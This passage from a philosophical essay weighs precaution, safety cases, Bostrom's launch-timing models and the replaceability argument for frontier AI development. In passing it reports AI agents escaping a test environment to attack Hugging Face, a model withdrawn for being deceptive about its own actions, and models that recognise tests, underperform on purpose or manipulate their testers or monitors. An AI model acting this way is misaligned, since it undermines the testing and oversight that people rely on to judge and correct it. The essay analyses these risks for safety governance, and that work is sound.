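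- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in ways they cannot accept.
- The bad outcomes are realistic.

The job offer fails at least two of these, because we know that planes rarely crash and because most people care a lot about having a better job. For frontier AI, the cautious option is to wait until developers show that more powerful models are safe.

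Frontier AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities, since Aaronson's and Häggström's estimates of the danger differ at least fivefold. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests that this condition may matter less than Gardiner thinks. We might concentrate on the worst case because we do not know the odds, or because worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when we do. The article defends the second reason as the better basis for precaution. That seems right about extinction, since we would have no less reason to be careful if someone proved that the chance was exactly 10 per cent.

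Extinction is clearly unacceptable. But maximin supports holding back only if the worst outcome of holding back is better than the worst outcome of proceeding, and that is open to doubt. If developers hold back, a plague might kill billions of people whom a better model would have saved, or a more reckless company might take the lead.

Aaronson and Häggström disagree about how realistic a catastrophe is, but Gardiner's condition requires only a credible way for one to happen, even if it is unlikely. Agents that break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, make one step in such a scenario more credible.

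The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy person with a comfortable life might care little about what more powerful models would add, but a patient with an incurable disease might care a great deal. The length of the delay also matters. A permanent ban would give up all the benefits of more powerful models, whereas most people would lose little from six more months of testing. Some patients would still die in that time. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a duty to test first better than it supports a permanent ban.

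*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects reducing precaution to one rule. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit our intuitions better, and that nobody can rank them by strength. For example, it is sensible for a ship both to slow down in fog and to carry lifeboats, and neither precaution is a stronger version of the other. A developer may likewise need several kinds of precaution at once, whichever principle it accepts.

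### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

The discussion so far has treated the catastrophe as a single event, such as a model seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this a decisive risk and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. For example, fake news might erode trust in elections while automated attacks make banks less reliable and people lose their jobs. None of these would end civilisation, but a country suffering from all of them might not survive a crisis it would once have managed.

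One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that damage can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered, so it does not show that a collapse would be permanent.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, explains that the distinction creates a problem for precaution. Very roughly, she understands the precautionary principle as the rule that we should not choose a policy that is sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. Drawing on Johanna Thoma, she points out that we get different answers depending on whether we apply the principle to one decision or to many. Suppose a regulator forbids anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe,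 and each of 50 new systems adds a tenth of a percentage point. No system comes near the limit, but together they add five points. The limit is also likely to be vague, so even someone who knows she is close to it can say that one more system makes no difference.

Vredenburgh thinks the same problem arises for sudden catastrophes, and her point resembles Häggström's warning about judging releases one at a time. If we judge models one at a time, the principle may even require us to build them, because the benefits are large and the added risk is tiny, but if we judge them all together, it probably recommends caution. The principle doesn't specify which approach to take, and she expects politicians to choose the narrower one, as they have with climate change.

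Vredenburgh was commenting on work by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who agree with her about politics but think an ideal regulator would avoid the problem. This year's development makes next year's more likely, because people come to depend on AI and find it harder to give up, so the regulator should count that effect as part of this year's risk. If the risk keeps rising, it must pass the permitted level at some point, even if nobody can tell exactly when. This works only if the regulator applies the limit to the total risk rather than to the risk each model adds. That is surely the better approach, because someone who dies in a catastrophe loses just as much whether one model caused it or fifty did.

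It also limits what we can ask of a single company. A developer might be able to show that its own model will not escape, but it cannot show that everyone's models together will not weaken society. For sudden catastrophes, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons. For accumulating ones, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings. Vredenburgh suggests stress tests like those central banks use to see whether banks could survive a sudden shock.

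The alternative is to wait for an accident and then tighten the rules. Vredenburgh doubts that this would work for accumulating risks, because a weakening system can keep absorbing shocks until it is about to fail. Before the financial crisis, a bank short of cash could borrow from another, so its trouble did not lead to stricter rules. Waiting may also be wrong in itself, because a regulator who neglects safety in the hope that an accident will win support for a ban is using the accident's victims as a mere means. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they favour making the most of accidents that happen anyway, not causing or allowing them.

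### Whether strong precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any choice that might cause serious harm, rules out both acting and not acting. A developer might have a model that is very good at finding security flaws in hospital software. If the developer releases it, criminals may use it to shut hospitals down. If the developer withholds it, the flaws will remain and criminals may find them anyway. The principle forbids both choices. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

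Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, answers by requiring precautions to be proportionate. A precaution must first be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it must not also count against it. It should also be efficient, so we should prefer the less burdensome of two consistent precautions. Withholding the model is inconsistent because there is a credible way that doing so could also shut hospitals down. Releasing it first to the people who maintain the software, and to everyone else after they have repaired the flaws, seems to be consistent. If the repairs take three months, waiting a year would be inefficient.

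Steel holds the dangers of delay to the same standard of evidence as the dangers of release, so a developer cannot escape precaution by inventing a far-fetched disaster that only its next model could prevent. This approach helps less when both dangers are credible and equally grave. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes of unknown probability, so his objection does not apply to every version of the precautionary principle that a critic of frontier AI might use.

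### The doomed rock climber

A stranger objection is that making AI safer may make the eventual disaster worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine that you are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling. Falling now will break a few bones, but falling from higher up may kill her, so you should not give her the chalk.

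They think the same reasoning applies to AI:

1. At some point an AI system will fail disastrously, killing at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. We should expect safety measures to delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels do not become more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

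An optimist will reject the first premise and say that safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Proponents of the argument reply that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires more and more precision, while causing damage requires none. They accept that AI could also help with safety, but say there will be periods when its power to do harm is ahead, and that the later such a period comes, the more harm it will do.

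These are reasons to expect a failure, but the argument works only if failure is close to certain. Suppose that an early failure without safety measures would kill 10,000 people, and a later failure with them would kill a million. If the later failure is certain, the measures lead to 990,000 more deaths. If they reduce the chance of it ever happening to below 1 per cent, they save lives on average. That is hard to achieve, so Cappelen and colleagues are right that modest improvements might not be enough.

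This calculation assumes that an early failure would end the climb. A climber with a broken leg stops, but an industry might carry on after a disaster and have a worse one later. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first attack will then be on the town. They reply that with AI we cannot be sure the larger disasters are coming anyway, and that a small one might make people careful enough to prevent them. The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to this reply, because OpenAI strengthened its safeguards afterwards, but the argument tells us to withhold such safeguards.

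The argument from Cappelen and colleagues is weaker against a duty to show safety than against safety work in general, because the duty holds developers back until they have shown that it is safe to proceed. Cappelen and colleagues say that their argument might even support banning some kinds of AI research. However, if the standard of proof is too low, the duty can help risky development continue, since the developer gets permission to build a more powerful model each time one passes an easy test.

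### What would count as showing safety

Operators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have to show that these are safe enough, without proving that they will never cause a disaster. This comparison answers another objection developers may raise, that the demand is impossible because nobody can prove that a model will never cause one. The dispute is over how good the evidence must be.

Häggström gives two examples of people going ahead without good enough evidence of safety. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them found this very unlikely, but in their 1946 report they still called further work "highly desirable". In 2023 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that more research was needed, and released it. Both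 decisions turned out well, but the people who made them lacked the evidence to know they would.

Since then, many developers have adopted capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they must take extra precautions. METR introduced the idea of policies built on such thresholds in 2023, and counts twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the "Critical" level if it could open up new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

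Safety cases are meant to show whether a developer has been careful enough, since a threshold only marks the point at which it should take more care. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A developer that wants to train agents to find software flaws might argue that the agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors would detect it if they did, and that staff would then stop them in time. It would need evidence for each step, such as the results of attempts to break out and the time staff took to respond in drills. Critics can then challenge a particular step, which is much harder to do with a list of test scores. They might ask, for example, whether an agent clever enough to get out could also fool the monitors.

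*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan 2026) likewise describes a safety case as an argument that a system is *acceptably* safe to deploy in a given context. The argument cannot establish what counts as acceptable, so someone has to decide that.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for these documents, but admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways as they grow more capable. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that several senior managers would review each case, and that any of them could veto the run. The run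 would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company. But by November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model needed a safety review before it moved from research to internal use, and another before release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether the September guidelines would be enough, but thought that carrying them out in full would put developers "miles ahead" of existing practice.

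The vetoes would make it harder for one impatient manager to get a run approved. But every manager with a veto works for the company that wants the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, may reject its advice. A burden of proof means little if developers decide for themselves whether they have met it. Ramakrishnan's proposal for independent experts would help, especially if the experts could refuse permission.

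OpenAI has since accepted the general principle for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November the company proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. But the Greek site InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), points out that the proposal leaves open how it would be enforced, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code.

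### Why testing may not be enough

Even an honest and independent judge would need evidence, and Häggström gives three reasons for thinking that tests before release cannot supply it.

The first is that no finite set of tests can cover everything a model will meet in use. People kept discovering new abilities in frontier models for months after their release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience inside the company. When staff began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from these failures and improved its monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. It took this as support for deploying models in stages and learning from each stage. That is reasonable if the early failures are small, but it means that some of the evidence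 of safety arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk.

Häggström's next reason is that a model might recognise a test and behave well, or hide what it can do, until the test is over. A developer can trust the results only if it already knows that the model is unable or unwilling to deceive it, which is part of what the tests were supposed to establish. In 2025 OpenAI still listed deliberate underperformance as a subject for research and had no mature tests for it. Its September 2026 guidelines say that developers should track whether models notice that they are being tested, and stop if this happens too often. Such tracking helps only if the model does not hide that it has noticed.

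Finally, testing is dangerous because the developer has to run the model and let staff work with it. Häggström worries about a model that is good enough at manipulation to influence its testers. A developer would have to rule this out before testing began. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework to deal with it through other policies. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a test can also do harm without manipulation.

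Tests are still useful, because failing one is much better evidence of danger than passing one is of safety. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor.

A safety case can also rely on isolating the model instead of on its good behaviour. If agents have no connection to the outside world, their honesty matters less, and the developer can test the barrier by having its strongest models attack it. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests its barriers this way, though it warns against relying on isolation alone. This argument works best for a model in a laboratory. It is much weaker for a model that millions of people use with access to their email and files, and it fails once a developer has published the weights. A developer that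 takes the burden of proof seriously would therefore have to keep some models in the laboratory long after they were ready to sell.

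## The view that fast development is worth a high risk

Keeping a model in the laboratory can also lead to deaths, if the model would have helped to cure diseases. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a high risk of catastrophe may be worth taking to develop AI that could prevent most of these deaths by curing all diseases and making old people young again.

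Other writers have compared building such a system to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. She may die on the operating table, but without the operation she will probably die within months, and if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. She can therefore reasonably accept a high risk. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in a similar position, because without superintelligence we will all die within a few decades. The passengers in Häggström's taxi, by contrast, could safely wait for the bridge to come down.

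Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only for how they affect particular people, in this case those already alive. He leaves for later work the impersonal view, on which everyone who might live in the future also counts.

### The break-even point

Suppose we must launch superintelligence now or never. If we never launch it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (just over 30). If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

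Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.971.

The break-even point is therefore about 97 per cent. In general, it is one minus the ratio of life expectancy without superintelligence to life expectancy with it. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even point would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent, which is still above the range Amodei gives for the risk, 10 to 25 per cent.

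In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he did not intend this model to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The figure is only the level of risk above which launching no longer raises life expectancy under the model's assumptions. The calculation does not account for who gets the extra years or whether people value the thousandth year as much as the fiftieth.

### How long to wait

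A developer could also launch later, after more safety research, but some people would die during the wait. In Bostrom's next model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *r*),

where *a* is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *b* is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

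| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, launching at once is usually best when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little while people go on dying. A short wait is enough when the work is fast, and long waits are best at speeds in between.

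Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its level each year. Under the formula, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. On a person-affecting view, the best reason for accepting a high risk is that most people now alive would die before a much safer launch. Getting the risk down to 1 per cent would take about 76 years, and by then some 85 per cent of them would have died.

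### Discounting, diminishing value and the worse off

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait was originally 9.4 years. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, centuries of extra life are worth less to them, and the best wait rises to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years.

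Few people would stake their lives on a coin flip that might double their remaining years, which suggests that extra years are worth less to someone who already expects many. Allowing for this raises the wait to 8.4 years, with a 21 per cent risk at launch. These adjustments have modest effects here, but larger ones when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the 3 per cent discount alone changes the result from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait.

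The best launch date also differs between people. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left should accept a 48 per cent risk, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it is 13 per cent. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, and Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

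One objection is that a person who reaches seventy has already had a full life, so the young have the stronger claim to protection. Bostrom replies that old age seems less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people want more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds were willing to give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

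### Moving fast, then pausing

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after developers have built a system they could launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, developers need five years to reach that point, and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year in the meantime. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for three or four months, 25 per cent for the next year, and 5 per cent after that. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years.

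If developers could skip the first five years, the best policy in the model would be to skip them and still pause for 1.3 years. By the paper's figures, this raises the risk at launch from about 20 to 26 per cent but avoids five years of ordinary deaths. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, developers should test the system and use the results to decide when to launch.

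This advice depends on an assumption about how safety research will go, which nobody has yet been able to check. It also assumes that the system is fairly safe before launch. Bostrom's models place the whole risk of catastrophe at launch, but OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If an unreleased system can cause a catastrophe, building one sooner is more dangerous than the models imply.

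Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that other factors also affect which date is best overall. For example, a badly designed pause could push research into military programmes or turn into a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, since this requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, shorter than many of the pauses his model recommends.

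### Häggström's reply

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom argue for rushing ahead and, when challenged, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. The restriction surprised Häggström all the more because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade people to take the far future seriously.

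Bostrom told other critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth, and that studying the parts separately helps, as he did with the impersonal view in earlier papers. This is a good defence of writing the paper, whose full title limits its scope to existing people. But he also states flatly in the paper that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and he accepted that people might well quote his conclusions without the qualifications.

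Häggström also objects that the models measure people's wellbeing and largely ignore their preferences. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Someone might reply that these people are confused about what is good for them. Häggström calls this reply paternalism, and he rejects it when pursuing a longer life means a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies.

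His last complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. Bostrom replies to a similar objection that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that such an analysis is useful whoever ought to decide about AI. That is true, but it means the models cannot show that a developer is entitled to launch, just as good odds do not entitle a surgeon to operate on a patient who refuses. Launching would also be worth the risk for some people but not for others, since the old and the young should accept such different risks.

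### Wanting the world to go on

Most people care about what happens after they die, and Bostrom allows for some of this. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, so he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. The wish for humanity to survive does not cancel out, and it can make a large difference. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine in the case where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from 32 to 16 per cent.

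In the models, a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone also counts the same as killing 32 per cent of people for certain. But survivors could have children and carry on what the dead had cared about, so anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the chance of extinction is worse. And hardly anyone would kill a third of humanity to give the rest very long lives.

Bostrom replied that killing randomly chosen people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same. This reply applies better to a government that declines to ban AI than to a developer, because the developer builds and launches the system.

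Applying the model to earlier generations makes the problem clearer. Imagine that people in 1900 had a machine with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 10 per cent chance of giving them each 1,400 years of life. Using it would have raised their life expectancy to 140 years, but most of us are very glad they didn't have one.

Bostrom answers that governments do not give future people equal weight, since they spend far more on amenities for today's citizens than on managing nuclear waste or preventing climate change. But someone can care less about future people than about her neighbours and still think extinction would be terrible.

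Philosophers also disagree about the person-affecting view itself. Suppose a couple can have a child now whose life will be barely good, or wait and have a different child whose life will be wonderful. Having the first child makes nobody worse off, since the second would never exist, so some person-affecting views permit it. Elliott notes in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that philosophers long considered this the most serious objection to such views. A growing number now accept that having the first child is permissible, and others have developed versions of the view that avoid this conclusion. The view is respectable, but it is too controversial to be the only basis for a decision that could end the human race.

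### Whether everyone would live longer

The figure of 1,400 years assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. If only a tenth of people got it and the rest still had 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even point would still be 77 per cent. But for the nine-tenths who got nothing, any risk would be a loss. The models also treat death as the worst outcome, although a launch might leave people alive under a cruel and permanent dictatorship.

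Medicine might also defeat ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would change the answer. He says that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, since most of us would still be alive then. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, and notes that progress has been slow so far. But he does not estimate how likely it is, and the case for speed depends heavily on that. The case also depends on whether developers could build specialised medical systems that speed up research without the dangers of a general system.

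### The impersonal case

Someone who counts future people equally with present people will usually want slower development. On Bostrom's conservative figure of 10^16 future people, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 100 trillion lives. At the present death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they made extinction less likely. The main danger of delay is that something else might destroy humanity first, or that a pause might become permanent. A developer who appeals both to today's patients and to a vast future is therefore using two arguments that usually support different speeds.

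The impersonal view could justify more risk if the vast future could be valuable without human beings. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks attacks this idea in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He criticises total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing minus suffering, whoever has it. If AIs could feel pleasure, and could produce far more of it than humans from the same resources, then on this view the resources should go to the AIs. Philosophers call such a being a utility monster. Hendrycks concludes that a utilitarian might replace humanity with happy AIs, or at least risk our extinction for the chance of creating them.

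Hendrycks thinks this is a practical danger because many influential people at AI companies lean towards utilitarianism. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. Hendrycks accepts that the influential utilitarians he discusses may not endorse extinction. But he imagines the public voting to keep humans in control, and utilitarians releasing AIs anyway because they fear the vote will prevent an enormous amount of future happiness.

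Defenders of utilitarianism reply that a system that escaped human control would probably not fill the universe with happiness, because it would pursue whatever goals it had. Nobody knows whether AIs can feel anything, and if they can, they might suffer. A utilitarian who takes this uncertainty seriously has a strong reason to avoid extinction and to wait until people understand AI minds much better. Many people with utilitarian sympathies have spent years warning about extinction. Critch's figure is one researcher's estimate, and it does not show that such beliefs have influenced any release.

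They also deny that a theory must be false because its conclusions shock us, since impartiality would have shocked slave owners too. Hendrycks prefers eigenism, which weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them. Eigenism explains why parents may favour their own children, but critics worry that it could also excuse favouring one's own race or sex.

The vote is the harder case for utilitarians. They can say that overriding the public would destroy trust, and that people who feel sure they know better are often wrong. These are good reasons to respect the vote, but they depend on consequences, so a utilitarian who expected a large enough gain would have to set them aside. A rights theorist can say that the developer has no right to gamble with other people's lives, however much happiness might follow.

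## Whether it matters that someone else would build it

Developers accused of gambling with other people's lives often answer that someone else would do it anyway, and less carefully. This replaceability argument holds that an act is permissible, or less wrong, because someone else would otherwise do the same or worse. If the argument is sound, it weakens several objections to frontier development. For example, Häggström's taxi driver would have a better case for jumping the bridge if a drunk were about to seize the wheel and try the jump himself.

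The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a frank version of this argument in November 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. He thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. In his view, cures and economic growth do not justify the risk, probably not even for someone who cares only about people now living, because a few more years of safety research would serve them better. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it instead. Carlsmith would like to see every developer held back, but he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own.

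The argument for a company has roughly these steps:

1. Others will try to build superintelligence whether or not this company does.
2. The total danger is lower with this company in the race than without it.
3. A company may do something dangerous if doing it lowers the total danger.
4. So this company may take part.

Carlsmith does not put it this way, and he is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm. He also thinks an employee can rely instead on the claim that her *own* work makes things better. A safety researcher's work might do that even if the world would be better off without the company.

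### Whether it is coming anyway

Anthropic itself argues, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

"Regardless" could mean regardless of what Anthropic does, which is plausible because several other companies are building the same thing. It could also mean regardless of what anyone does, which is much harder to believe about a technology that only a handful of companies can afford to develop. The argument needs only the first meaning, but this makes it oddly circular when every company uses it. Suppose each of five developers would stop if the other four did. Each carries on, correctly pointing out that the others are doing the same. Even if this excuses a company for carrying on today, the company has no excuse for failing to find out whether the others would stop.

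Even if someone else would build it, they might build it later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on making models behave as intended. If he is right, a company that brings superintelligence forward by a year does serious harm even if a rival would eventually have built it. Anyone who defends taking part has to show that the company's good influence outweighs the loss of that time.

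### Whether taking part lowers the danger

In November 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained how Anthropic is supposed to make the whole industry safer through what he calls a race to the top. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Anthropic also publishes safety methods that others can copy.

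Amodei admits that a leading company does more to improve other companies' practices but also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards both better practices and superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei had already argued that the record supports his strategy, since Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead. Critics point out that some early backers came away believing Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, yet by its own account it did so with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024.

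Nobody can check these claims against a world without Anthropic. Carlsmith says he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines the company gone, but he adds that one must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead, which might include making a rival more careful or advising a government. He also sees a drawback in having so many safety-minded people at one company, because they may come to think alike and grow reluctant to criticise it.

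### George the chemist

Bernard Williams invented a famous case to show that taking part might not be justified even if it really would lower the danger. George, a chemist with a family to support, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research much more zealously.

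A consequentialist who accepts these facts must tell George to take the job. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what others do. He argued that consequentialism attacks George's integrity by requiring him to abandon his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that useful. The obvious reply is that George cares more about keeping his hands clean than about the people the weapons will kill.

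Carlsmith's position differs from George's because George could do good in the laboratory only by working slowly or badly, whereas research on making models safe is worth doing well. George's case better fits an engineer who dislikes the race but works on making models more powerful because she thinks her replacement would be keener.

Jonathan Glover used an example to examine the idea that one person makes no difference. A hundred armed bandits come to a village, and each steals one man's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred men. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has done any one man a noticeable harm. Glover concluded that a share of a harm counts even when it is too small to perceive. This rules out the excuse that one engineer among thousands does not matter. It does not answer the replaceability argument, which is that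 another bandit would have taken the same beans.

Christopher Kutz's account of complicity applies to the argument that someone else would build it. He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz held that each airman was still accountable for it, because he intended to do his part in what they did together. On this view, an airman's accountability doesn't depend on whether someone else would have flown the plane.

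Kutz's idea applies most naturally inside a company, where employees knowingly work on a common project. It applies less well between rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither means to do its part in the other's plan. A developer is responsible for the danger it creates, but merely competing does not make it complicit in a rival's recklessness.

### From 20 to 19 per cent

These views disagree about the following invented case. If a new company stays out of AI development, the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 20 per cent. If it enters, there is a 5 per cent chance that its own model causes the catastrophe, but the chance that another company's model does falls to 14 per cent. Assuming that only one model can cause it, the total risk is then 19 per cent.

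A consequentialist would say the company should enter if it has no better option. A change of one percentage point in the probability that all eight billion people die changes the expected number of deaths by 80 million.

Someone who takes complicity seriously will focus on the 5 per cent risk from the company's own model, which amounts to 400 million expected deaths. The company and everyone who knowingly helped build the model will be responsible for any deaths it causes. We don't ordinarily let people endanger others to stop someone else from endangering them more. An engineer who joins the company shares in creating that danger, and reducing its rivals' risk by six percentage points does not cancel it.

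The best reply is that the same people are in danger either way. The usual objection to sacrificing some people for others concerns victims who gain nothing. Here everyone's chance of dying falls from 20 to 19 per cent, so a contractualist who judges risks before the outcome is known will struggle to find anyone with reason to object. A surgeon may operate on similar grounds on an unconscious patient, who cannot consent, but the company could ask the public for its consent.

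A small error could also reverse the case for entry. If the company has overestimated its influence by two points, so that the risk from its rivals falls only to 16 per cent, the total is 21 per cent and entering has made things worse. Estimates of AI risk are far too imprecise for anyone to detect an error of that size, and the people making this one stand to profit from entry. The same staff might also do more good elsewhere. If they could reduce the total to 18 per cent by working for regulators and universities, even a consequentialist should tell them to do that. A company that appeals to replaceability therefore needs evidence of a large benefit, and its own estimate of a one-point gain is not enough.

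### Two kinds of race

Everyone would be safer if all the companies slowed down together, and whether they can depends partly on what each wants. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described their position as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, two companies each choose to hold back or to race. In each cell below, the first number is how good the outcome is for company A and the second is how good it is for company B.

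| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

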